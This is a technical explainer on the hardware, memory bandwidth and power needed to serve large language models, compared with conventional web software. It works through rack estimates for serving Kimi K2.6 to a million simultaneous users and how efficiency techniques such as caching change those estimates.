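# Why AI infrastructure scales differently from conventional software: compute, memory and power as physical limits

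## Why web software grows cheaply and large models do not

AI infrastructure is the equipment that trains and runs artificial-intelligence models: specialised processors and their memory, the buildings that house them, and the electricity supply. A web service can usually take on many more users with little extra equipment, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, needs processors, memory and power roughly in proportion to its use because of the computation behind each request. This limits how fast such models can spread.

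### What one more user costs a website

The marginal cost of a service is the cost of serving one more request or user. For most web services it is close to zero. When someone opens a page, a server looks up a few records, fills in a template and sends the result, which typically occupies one core of an ordinary processor for thousandths of a second. Often the server can skip this work and send a copy from a cache, a store of ready answers. A newspaper, for example, can compose an article page once and send the same page to every reader. If traffic still outgrows the machines, the service can add general-purpose servers, the same kind that run payrolls and online shops. Cloud companies keep large pools of them and can rent them out within minutes.

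Software companies can offer flat-rate subscriptions and earn high gross margins because additional use costs them little. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a heavy user of Google Workspace costs Google little more than a light one. He adds that software companies could grow tenfold or a hundredfold at short notice because physical constraints did not limit them.

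The launch of the phone game Pokémon GO in July 2016 was one of the hardest tests of how easily web software can grow. Stone (2016) gives Google's account in *Bringing Pokémon GO to life on Google Cloud*. Niantic, the game's developer, had planned for a worst case of about five times the traffic it expected, but traffic reached fifty times the expected level. Google supplied the extra capacity from its own stock, which eventually came to many tens of thousands of processor cores. Before the Japanese launch, engineers made room for more than a thousand additional machines in the cluster. Japan then brought in three times as many new players as the United States had two weeks earlier, without incident. Niantic's technology chief, Phil Keslin, said in Silicon UK's *How Google Cloud Helped Pokémon Go Cope* that the scale-up took just four of the company's own engineers.

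Stone was advertising a Google service, and the launch went less smoothly than that summary suggests. According to Business Insider's *The insane crush on Pokemon Go servers was 50 times worse*, players overloaded the servers, Niantic paused the international rollout, and the game stayed unreliable for a week or two. But Google already had the machines, and most of the fixes Stone lists were to software, such as a newer version of the program that manages the cluster and a different system for spreading traffic across it. Niantic later told Google Cloud that during live events the game's load climbs from 400,000 transactions a second to nearly a million within minutes.

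One game could be a lucky case. Evidence for the whole industry comes from Masanet, Shehabi, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, who estimated how much electricity the world's data centres used between 2010 and 2018. A co-author, Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, set out the main figures:

| Worldwide, 2010 to 2018 | Change |
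|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity use | 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (up 6%) |
| Compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) | 6.5 times the 2010 level |
| Physical servers | up 30% |
| Installed storage | 26 times |
| Internet traffic of data centres | 11 times |

If 30% more servers carry 6.5 times as many virtual machines, each virtual machine takes a fifth of the hardware it used to, which matches the fivefold drop the researchers found. Operators had been running many machines well below capacity and learned to pack several workloads onto each. The servers also became about four times as energy-efficient, and the buildings used less energy for cooling and other overheads. Electricity per compute instance fell by around 20% a year, to about a sixth of its starting level after eight years.

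This is good evidence that web computing grew without a matching growth in power. It is weaker evidence about marginal cost, because it doesn't separate the little work each request needed from efficiency gains that happened to roughly keep pace with demand. Some of those gains, such as putting idle servers to use, can't be repeated. The researchers said only that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly flat for one more doubling of demand after 2018, provided industry and governments kept pushing for efficiency.

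Data-centre electricity use has since risen. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts it at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. This estimate and the earlier one come from different teams, so the ratio between them is approximate, but consumption seems to have more than doubled in seven years. In 2025 alone it rose 17%, and at data centres focused on AI it rose 50%.

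### What a model computes for each answer

A large language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It handles text in tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Numbers called parameters, or weights, define the calculation. Training sets these numbers once, over weeks or months on thousands of processors. Running the trained model to answer requests is called serving, or inference.

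A large model has to compute every token of its answer, whereas web software can look up a record. To produce one token, the computer passes the text so far through the weights and gets a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Large models often use only part of their weights for any given token, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use. A model that uses 30 billion weights per token, for example, performs 60 billion operations for each token it writes and about as many for each token of the request. A 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token request therefore takes some 540 trillion operations, plus those for attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it. A web server that spends a few thousandths of a second on a page performs perhaps tens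 of millions. The two kinds of operation are not directly comparable, but the gap is a factor of millions, too large for more careful accounting to close.

The weights also have to reach the processor. Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each. A busy server reads nearly all of them from memory each time it adds one token to the answers it is writing. Memory bandwidth, the speed of this transfer in bytes per second, often limits output more than the arithmetic does.

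Ordinary servers are poor at both jobs, so providers use accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An accelerator does a huge number of multiplications at once but does little else well.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor in the same package. HBM consists of layers of the same kind of memory chip that computers and phones use, placed so close to the processor that data arrives very quickly. In the Nvidia system that Epoch AI modelled, a rack of 72 accelerators called the GB200 NVL72, the combined HBM delivers 576 terabytes a second, enough to read all of Kimi K2.6 in just under a thousandth of a second. Output speed depends closely on this bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* shows that one Nvidia accelerator with 1.67 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor wrote 1.70 times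 as many tokens a second with the same model.

The racks stand in a data centre, a building that supplies servers with power, cooling and network connections. AI puts unusual demands on the building. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single advanced rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

Cost therefore rises with use. Heim's rule of thumb is that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, and that ten times as many people using it ten times as heavily need close to a hundred times the computing power. The relationship is only approximate because requests that a machine handles together share each reading of the weights, so one more user on a half-empty rack adds little cost. Once the rack is full, however, the provider needs another, and there is no pool of idle racks comparable in scale to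 the server pools that Google drew on in 2016. Heim says there would not be enough computing power to serve everyone if AI had a hundred times more users tomorrow.

Customers have already run into the limit. In late March 2026 some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that their sessions would use up the allowance faster at peak hours. In November 2026 a survey by the research firm Futurum, reported by its analyst Nick Patience, found that limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Google's Gemini. The survey counted the allowances of cheaper plans as well as true capacity caps, so these percentages partly reflect pricing rather than a lack of machines.

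### Randomness does not explain the cost

The randomness of a language model's output has almost nothing to do with why it costs more to run than ordinary software. Ordinary software usually gives the same output every time, while a model's output varies, and a common explanation of the cost difference is that this variation prevents anyone from storing and reusing the model's answers. But chance enters only at the end of each step, when the server picks a token from the probabilities it has computed. Operators control the pick with a setting called temperature, and at temperature zero the server always takes the most probable token. It still has to do all the arithmetic that produces the probabilities, so the answer costs as much as before.

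Chance does not prevent storage either. A provider could keep an answer that came from a random pick and hand it to the next person who asks the same question. This seldom helps because requests seldom match. People attach their own documents, their own code and the conversation so far, and a stored answer to a slightly different request is often useless. (Providers can reuse part of the work on passages that do repeat, which is one of the main gains in efficiency.)

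In practice, a model's answers vary even at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many people's requests together, and the order of addition depends on how many requests there are. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a calculation, which occasionally changes the choice of a token and then the rest of the answer. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server returns exactly the same results.

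Engineers can remove this variation by forcing one fixed order of addition, but this makes serving more expensive because the fixed order is often not the fastest. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% on a small model, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. With larger models, *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods cut a server's output by up to 74%. In one of its measurements, the time to add a token to each of 32 answers rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. CoRun's own method, which pads every group of requests to the same size so that the fast programs always add in the same order, reduced this to 32.6 milliseconds. *EigenAI* (2026) reported an added delay of only about 1.8%. Identical answers took longer to produce in all these tests, but how much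 longer evidently depends a great deal on the software and the model.

### A difference of degree

Web software also needs physical infrastructure. Search engines and video sites needed very large data centres long before chatbots, and in 2018 data centres already used about 1% of the world's electricity. Pokémon GO needed tens of thousands of cores and still crashed in its first days.

Some AI requests use little energy. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres consume now. It also finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, far faster than the 20% annual decline that kept the web's consumption flat. These efficiency gains alone would reduce AI's electricity use.

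The energy used by large models is growing because people use them more and for heavier work. Generating video, reasoning at length before answering, and carrying out a task over many steps as an agent can each take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply. The web also had heavy uses, especially video, but a video site prepares a film once and sends out copies, while a model computes each customer's work afresh. Web software and large models therefore differ mainly in how closely their need for equipment follows use, and in how long new equipment takes to arrive.

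### The estimate, and an example to carry through it

How fast large models can spread therefore depends partly on factories, building sites and power stations. To estimate it, a forecaster first works out how much hardware a given amount of use requires, then allows for efficiency gains, which can change the answer severalfold. The forecaster also needs to know the supplies of processors, memory and power, any of which may run short first, and when planned data centres will open. Costs and prices matter too, because they determine who gets served while capacity is scarce. A forecast has to combine all of these factors and the uncertainty in each.

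The example used in every step is a service sending text to one million people at the same moment. It runs Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks, as in Epoch AI's calculation. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but Epoch AI guesses that at least one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, so the example probably underestimates what a frontier service needs. Each person has sent 8,000 tokens, a question with some attached material, and gets 1,000 tokens back at 35 tokens a second, which is several times faster than people read.

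A million simultaneous users create a far bigger load than a million registered users, most of whom are not using the service at any given time. Each answer takes about 29 seconds to arrive, so about 35,000 new requests come in every second, or three billion a day if the load stays constant. The machines have to generate 35 million tokens a second and process another 280 million as input. The total is about a quarter of the 1.2 billion tokens a second that Google reported processing across all its products in the spring of 2026.

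## Estimating the hardware a service needs

To size the hardware for a service, a forecaster calculates how much arithmetic each request takes and how many bytes the machine has to move for it, then compares both with what the machine can do in a second. For the service with one million simultaneous users, this gives about 88 racks of 72 chips each. An estimate based on one measured test is about 350 racks, and much longer inputs would raise the number into the thousands.

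### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A server handles each request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole input at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and it can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one.

The KV cache connects the two stages. A model processes text through a series of layers, and in each layer attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones. To do this, the model turns every token into a key and a value, both lists of numbers. It matches later tokens against the key and passes on the value where the match is strong. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the answer grows, so the server computes them once and stores them in the cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the entire text again for every new token. However, it must read the stored keys and values from memory at every step.

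The two stages therefore strain different parts of the machine. During prefill, the chip reads a weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of input tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. During decode, it reads the same weight to produce just one new token per user. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's older H100 chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but that decode for a single user needs only one operation per byte when each weight takes up two bytes. More than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is then idle.

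### The rule and the formulas

Computing and moving data can happen at the same time, because the chip can fetch the weights for the next layer while it works on the present one. A stage therefore takes roughly as long as the slower of the two:

Stage time = the longer of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes ÷ bytes per second)

Epoch AI uses this rule to estimate the world's serving capacity. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, and adds a term for the time chips spend waiting for one another.

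Four formulas supply the operations and the bytes.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Operations on weights, per token | 2 × weights in use |
| Operations for attention, per token | 2 × (key width + value width) × tokens of context × heads × layers |
| Bytes of weights | number of weights × bytes per weight |
| Bytes of KV cache, per user | numbers stored per token in each layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens of context |

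The factor of two is for one multiplication and one addition. Heads are copies of the attention step that run in parallel within a layer, and the width is the length of the list of numbers each head uses. The context is the input plus the part of the answer already written.

The number of numbers the cache holds per token depends on the model's design, and *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) describes the main variants. Standard attention stores a separate key and value for every head, or 2 × heads × head width numbers per layer. Grouped attention shares one key and one value among several heads, so the number of groups replaces the number of heads in that formula. Latent attention stores a single compressed list from which the model can compute the keys and values of all the heads.

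The type of attention a model uses greatly affects the size of its cache. Kimi K2.6 has 64 heads, each 128 numbers wide, so with standard attention it would store 16,384 numbers per token in each layer. It uses latent attention and stores 576, which makes its cache 28 times smaller. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to the size of its cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and uses latent attention, with Meta's Llama-3.1, which has 405 billion weights and uses grouped attention. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 kilobytes of cache per token, while Llama-3.1 needs 516.

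### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI's example from May 2026 shows how the formulas work. The model figures come from Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.6* page and Epoch AI, and the rack figures come from Nvidia. A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Input to the calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion, of which 32 billion are in use for each token |
| Storage per weight | half a byte |
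| KV cache | 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, one byte each |
| Rack's arithmetic | 720 petaflops at 4-bit precision, 360 at 8-bit |
| Rack's high-bandwidth memory | 13.4 terabytes, read at 576 terabytes a second |
| Request | 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 tokens out |

Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in blocks called experts, with 384 in each layer. In each layer, a token passes through only eight of these, plus one that all tokens share. This keeps the arithmetic low, but different users' tokens go to different experts, so once about a hundred people share the rack, it has to read nearly all of the model's trillion weights at each step.

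In prefill, applying the weights takes 64 billion operations per token. Attention compares each input token with 4,000 earlier ones on average, which adds about 8 billion operations. The chips perform these at the slower 8-bit rate. In total, the computation takes 0.11 millionths of a second per token, or 0.89 milliseconds (ms) for the whole input, which Epoch AI rounds to 1 ms. Reading the weights takes 0.87 ms, but the rack reads them only once for everyone in the group, so with ten users, computing takes about ten times as long as reading.

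During decode, reading memory takes longer than computing. Each step reads 500 gigabytes of weights at 576 terabytes a second, which takes 0.87 ms, so an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 868 ms of reading. The rack also reads each user's KV cache, which holds about 35 kilobytes per token. The text averages 8,500 tokens while the rack writes the answer, so the cache averages about 300 megabytes. Reading it once for each of the 1,000 tokens takes 0.52 ms per user in total.

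Decode needs little arithmetic by comparison. Each new token takes 64 billion operations on the weights and 68 billion on attention. Latent attention saves memory but needs roughly four times the attention arithmetic at this stage. According to the formulas, the whole 1,000-token answer needs 0.28 ms of computing per user. Epoch AI's article gives 0.3 ms but assigns it to a single step instead of the whole answer, and later uses 0.5 ms.

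For a group of B users, the times add up as follows.

| Stage | Computing | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 0.89 × B ms | 0.87 ms |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.28 × B ms | 868 + 0.52 × B ms |
| Both | 1.17 × B ms | 869 + 0.52 × B ms |

### What a batch saves

A batch is the group of requests that a machine processes together. Batching saves time because reading the weights takes 868 ms whether there are one hundred users or one thousand. It does not reduce the time spent reading caches, because each user has a different one and the rack must read them all.

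Servers can save more by starting on new requests while they write answers to the old ones. During decode the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory, so the server gives them the prefill of the next users in the meantime. With this overlap, which engineers call chunked prefill, serving a batch takes the longer of the two totals in the table's last row. Dividing the tokens by that time gives the rack's output on paper:

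| Users sharing the rack | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Rack's output, tokens per second | Speed for each user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 1.13 s | 443,000 | 890 |
| 1,340 | 1.56 s | 857,000 | 640 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 s | 857,000 | 170 |
| 24,500 | 28.6 s | 857,000 | 35 |

Going from 100 users to 500 quadruples the output and delays each answer by only a fifth of a second. The gain stops when the arithmetic units have no idle time left, which Epoch AI estimates happens at about 870 users. In its estimate, each user adds 1.5 ms of computing and 0.5 ms of data-moving, so the initial 869 ms gap between data-moving time and computing time shrinks by 1 ms per user. With the recomputed 1.17 and 0.52 ms, the limit is about 1,340 users. Davies and colleagues found the same kind of limit in their model of DeepSeek-V3, where decode alone ran out of arithmetic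 capacity when batches were large and texts short.

The rack can serve many more than 870 users, but beyond that point they share a fixed total output. At 870 users, each can in theory still get hundreds of tokens a second, and a text service needs only about 35. The number of users a rack can serve is therefore its total output divided by the speed promised to each user, and the exact point where batching stops helping hardly affects it.

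### From paper to real machines

Epoch AI's fuller calculation gives a theoretical output below 857,000 tokens per second, though the article reports it as 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another. The calculation accounts for attention not fully overlapping with other work, and it includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

Real machines fall short of both figures. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, and fitted three corrections. The chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, and each token took an extra 5 ms regardless of batch size. With these corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack drops to 400,000 output tokens per second.

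The 30% looks low partly because it accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* counts about 120 exchanges per pass through the model, because in each of 60 layers the chips have to send tokens to the right experts and then collect the results.

A forecaster can check the figure of 400,000 tokens a second by hand. At 35 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 28.6 seconds. Fixed delays take 5 seconds of that, and reading the weights at 30% of full speed takes 2.9. The remaining 20.7 seconds are enough to read the caches of about 12,000 users, at 1.73 ms each. Arithmetic at 65% efficiency would allow about 13,000 users, so memory sets the limit by a small margin. At 35 tokens a second each, 12,000 users receive 420,000 tokens a second. The match is partly luck, because the hand calculation leaves out speculative decoding, which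 would raise the output, and assumes perfect overlap, which overstates it.

The 400,000 figure is also an extrapolation. Epoch AI's uncorrected formulas overestimated the test results fivefold on average, though by less at high output, and the largest tests used far fewer than 72 chips. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis ran one of the tests closest to the example, using Kimi K2.5 with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Each chip handled 12,576 tokens a second, while each user received 36 a second.

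That figure has to include input tokens, because the 20 or more chips in the test handled at least 250,000 tokens a second, while the 4,096 users received only about 149,000 between them. Input makes up eight-ninths of the total, so a rack of 72 such chips would generate about 100,000 tokens a second, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The test didn't use speculative decoding, which Epoch AI estimates multiplies output by 1.6 to 2. Allowing for that still leaves a gap of at least a factor of two. Better software may since have closed it, or Epoch AI's estimate for the rack may be too high.

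### Racks for a million users

The million users need 35 million tokens a second. At 400,000 tokens a second per rack, the service needs 88 racks, which hold 6,336 chips. If racks perform only as well as in the SemiAnalysis test, it needs about 350 racks. The lower number is a reasonable starting point for a well-run service with current software, but a forecast should include the whole range.

The users' caches also have to fit in memory. Each of the 88 racks serves about 11,400 people, whose caches fill 3.4 terabytes, and the weights take another 0.5 terabytes. Each rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, so memory capacity doesn't limit this service. With standard attention, the same caches would fill about 97 terabytes, and the service would need several times as many racks just to hold them.

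The promised speed matters as much as the number of users. SemiAnalysis also measured how much the same type of chip can handle when each user gets a faster answer:

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Tokens handled per chip per second |
|---|---|
| 64 | 8,980 |
| 103 | 1,545 |
| 141 | 733 |

Answering a little more than twice as fast cuts the volume a chip can serve by a factor of twelve, because fast answers require small batches, which spread the work of reading the weights over fewer users. A chip therefore has no single serving speed, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* page does not give one.

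A new model can also change the number of racks needed. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, in July 2026. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them per token, so it does more than three times as much arithmetic on weights per token as K2.6. But only 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and at equal precision the cache takes about a third as much memory per token as K2.6's. K3 would need more racks for short requests, while for very long ones its smaller cache would offset part of the extra arithmetic. A forecaster therefore has to run the formulas again instead of scaling the 88 racks by the number of weights.

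### Long inputs

The example assumes inputs of 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI also calculated how much all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce with longer inputs. The last column applies the ratios from that calculation to the example's million users.

| Input length | Output of all racks, tokens per second | Racks for one million users |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 88 |
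| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 290 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 3,500 |

An input of 128,000 tokens is typical of a long session with a coding agent. Serving a million such users would take 3,500 racks, equal to 13% of all the GB200 racks sold by the end of 2025.

The input is 16 times longer in the last row than in the first, but the number of racks rises fortyfold because attention compares each input token with all the tokens before it. Doubling the input therefore quadruples this part of the work. By the formulas, prefill computing time per user rises from 0.89 ms in the short case to 57 ms for 128,000 tokens, of which attention takes 46 ms. Reading the cache takes only about 8 ms for the entire answer. With Epoch AI's corrections, these times give about 3,900 racks, close to the 3,500 that its totals imply.

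This long-input case is thus expensive mainly because of arithmetic. Epoch AI's article calculates that arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of 869 users when the input is 8,000 tokens, but at only 130 users when it is 25,000 tokens. For this case, those figures contradict the article's description of long requests as more memory-bound than short ones.

The description does fit decode on its own. At 128,000 tokens, one user's cache takes up 4.5 gigabytes, and once a rack serves more than about 110 users, reading their caches takes longer than reading the weights. Singh calls this point the crossover and points out that larger batches help little beyond it, because each user's cache has to be read separately.

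The hardware needed for prefill depends on how much of the input is new. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange, so the rack has to process all 128,000 tokens from scratch. A coding agent typically resends the same long text with a little added each time, so a server that has kept the cache can skip most of the prefill. The estimate of 3,500 racks is therefore high for agents but fair for people who each submit a different long document and ask one question. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek's service used ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill.

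### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

Chip makers have found it easier to speed up arithmetic than data movement. Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that this makes today's accelerators a poor match for decode, which generates one token at a time and so does little work on each byte it reads from memory. Between 2012 and 2022, 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's processors became 80 times faster, while their memory bandwidth increased 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to widen.

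Language models don't use 64-bit arithmetic, which is mostly for scientific computing, so the exact ratio has little relevance to AI. But arithmetic has also grown faster than bandwidth in Nvidia's latest racks at the precision that models use. The GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic of the GB200 and the same bandwidth. Nvidia lists the GB300's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at 2,520 petaflops and 1,400 terabytes a second, which is 3.5 times the arithmetic of the GB200 rack but only 2.4 times the bandwidth.

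A forecaster who converts old racks into new ones by comparing only their arithmetic speeds will therefore overestimate the new racks' performance, at least for decode. If Rubin racks reached the same fractions of their stated speeds, the million-user service would need between 25 and 36 of them. The lower number applies if arithmetic speed is the limit throughout, and the higher if bandwidth is.

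The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth is less clear for the world's stock of chips as a whole. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 grew 4.1 times a year, and it estimates that their total arithmetic capacity grew 3.4 times a year. Both totals depend on how many chips of each type companies buy, so total bandwidth can grow quickly even if bandwidth per chip lags behind arithmetic from one Nvidia generation to the next. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares chips on arithmetic, memory and communication between chips.

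### Common errors

The costliest mistake is to divide a chip's advertised speed by the operations per token. Nvidia's headline figure for the GB200 rack is 1,440 petaflops, but this applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary, or dense, calculations run at 720. Even the dense figure ignores the input, the attention step and everything that keeps a real rack below its peak. The estimate for the million users grows as these come in:

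| Method | Racks |
|---|---|
| Headline speed, output tokens only | 2 |
| Dense speed, output tokens only | 4 |
| Dense speed, with input and attention | 41 |
| Epoch AI's calibrated estimate | 88 |
| Scaled up from the SemiAnalysis test | about 350 |

Specifications can also change before a product reaches customers. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second per chip, but Nvidia's page now lists 19.2.

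Counting the input raises the estimate from 4 racks to 41, the largest jump in the table. The input is easy to leave out because companies usually describe a service by the text it writes. In the example the input is eight times as long as the answer, and for agents it can be more than a hundred times as long. Benchmarks can lead to the opposite mistake, counting input tokens as output. On output tokens alone, the racks reach a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate, but a reader who multiplies 12,576 tokens per chip by 72 gets about 900,000 per rack and may conclude that real racks reach twice the estimate.

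Forecasters also go wrong by sizing for average demand. The 88 racks are enough if a million people are waiting for answers at every moment of the day, which adds up to about three billion requests. If the same requests bunch together so that the busiest hour brings twice the average, the service needs 175 racks, and half of their capacity goes unused over the day. A provider that can't afford this has to shift some of the demand to quieter hours. Anthropic has tightened its peak-hour limits and offered incentives to use Claude at other times.

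## Allowing for gains in efficiency

A rack that serves a model today can usually serve more people a year later, because engineers keep finding ways to do less arithmetic and move fewer bytes for each token. The estimate of 88 racks for a million users already includes most of the well-known techniques, so dividing it by their gains would count them twice. The big saving it leaves out is the reuse of text the server has already processed. Reusing 95% of the input cuts the long-input case from about 3,900 racks to about 1,260, and memory replaces arithmetic as the limit.

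### What each technique saves

Removing a technique from the example and running the formulas again shows how much the technique helps. The table gives the results for inputs of 8,000 tokens, with Epoch AI's corrections for real machines and without speculative decoding. Under these conditions, the service as described needs 84 racks, close to Epoch AI's 88.

| Version of the million-user service | Racks | Limit |
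|---|---|---|
| As described | 84 | Memory bandwidth |
| One byte per weight instead of half a byte | about 130 | Arithmetic |
| Grouped attention with eight groups | about 300 | Memory bandwidth |
| All weights in use for every token | about 1,650 | Arithmetic |
| Standard attention | about 2,400 | Memory bandwidth |

Developers used to store each weight in 16 bits. Kimi K2.6 uses four, which allow only 16 different values, so small groups of weights share a scale factor that adjusts the range of those values. Halving the bits halves the bytes the rack reads. It also doubles the speed of the arithmetic on chips with circuits for the shorter numbers. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, and four bits can be halved only twice more, which leaves little to gain from this method.

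Using only part of the weights for each token saves much more. Kimi K2.6 performs 64 billion operations per token on its weights, while a model that used all trillion weights would perform 2 trillion. But the figure of 1,650 racks overstates the benefit, because the model using all trillion weights would probably also give better answers. The fair comparison is with a smaller model that uses all its weights and matches Kimi K2.6 in quality. The technique doesn't reduce the memory space or bandwidth a busy rack needs.

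How much memory a compressed cache saves depends on the attention method it replaces. Latent attention shrinks the cache by a factor of 28 compared with standard attention, but most large models already share keys and values among heads. Compared with grouped attention with eight groups, it shrinks the cache by a factor of about 3.5.

Speculative decoding speeds up the slowest part of the work, writing one token at a time. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the tokens are already available, as in prefill. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects. Each accepted token saves one reading of the weights and caches. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the output of decode for a given batch, but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2 because it doesn't speed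 up prefill.

Checking several tokens at once takes more arithmetic per pass, so the gain disappears when the rack has no arithmetic to spare. The short-input example is close to that point, because memory limits a rack to about 12,000 users and arithmetic limits it to about 13,000. Fewer passes also mean fewer fixed delays, but tripling decode speed would still raise the rack's capacity only to about 15,000 users.

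### Reusing text the server has already processed

The keys and values of a token depend only on the text up to that point. If a new request starts with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the server can therefore load the stored cache and process only what follows. If even one word near the beginning differs, the server has to recompute everything from that word on.

Coding agents benefit most because they resend nearly the same text at every step. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a benchmark made from real sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, agreed to share. The published records omit the text but keep each request's length and timing and how much of it repeats. SemiAnalysis found that servers could take more than 95% of the input in these sessions from the cache. Epoch AI assumed 80% when it converted software engineers' AI budgets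 into tokens.

In the example's long-input case, 95% reuse leaves only 6,400 of each request's 128,000 tokens to process. The server still has to compare each of those tokens with all the text before it, so prefill computing falls by a factor of about 11 rather than 20, from 57 milliseconds per user to 5. Decode takes as much work as before.

| Long-input service | Users per rack | Racks | Limit |
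|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 256 | 3,900 | Arithmetic |
| 80% reused | 710 | 1,400 | Arithmetic, narrowly |
| 95% reused | 790 | 1,260 | Memory bandwidth |
| 95% reused, with speculative decoding | 2,200 | 450 | Arithmetic, with memory nearly full |

Most of the saving comes from the first 80% of reuse. Beyond about 83%, further reuse doesn't reduce the number of racks, because each rack spends its time reading a 4.5-gigabyte cache for every user at every step. Speculative decoding then helps far more than it did with short inputs. The last row is a best case that assumes three tokens per pass and no wasted drafts. The totals depend on Epoch AI's corrections, which may be too generous by a factor of two or more, so the ratios between rows are more reliable than the totals.

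Reuse also takes up space, because the server has to keep an agent's cache while the agent waits for a program to finish or a person to reply. Agents wait often, so for them the amount of memory can matter as much as its speed. A rack has room for about 2,860 caches. With 790 active users, it can keep between two and three waiting sessions per active user, but with 2,200 it can keep only one for every three active users. When the space runs out, the server has to discard caches and redo the prefill, or move them to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives, which SemiAnalysis reports operators now do.

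### Cheaper serving of the same model

The statement that AI gets ten times cheaper every year can mean that the same model costs less to serve, that a smaller model can now do what once required a large one, or that developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. Forecasters often apply a rate measured for one of these to another.

The best recent figure for serving comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), which combined chip sales with an index of serving performance. Li found that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The index, set out in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), covers more than arithmetic, so the extra factor of 1.8 reflects newer hardware that suits this work better. This is probably partly because of the move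 from servers with eight closely linked chips to racks with 72.

Dividing the example's racks by 4.6 would be a mistake because most of that growth came from companies buying more chips, and the example already uses recent ones. The figure is useful for forecasting supply, where counting only arithmetic would have missed almost half of the growth in capacity for agents.

Better software also improves efficiency on hardware already in place. SemiAnalysis counts more than 50 improvements that its partners contributed to open serving programs in the benchmark's first months. Their combined effect is hard to express as an annual rate because an improvement that helps one model or chip may do little for another.

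### The same performance from a smaller model

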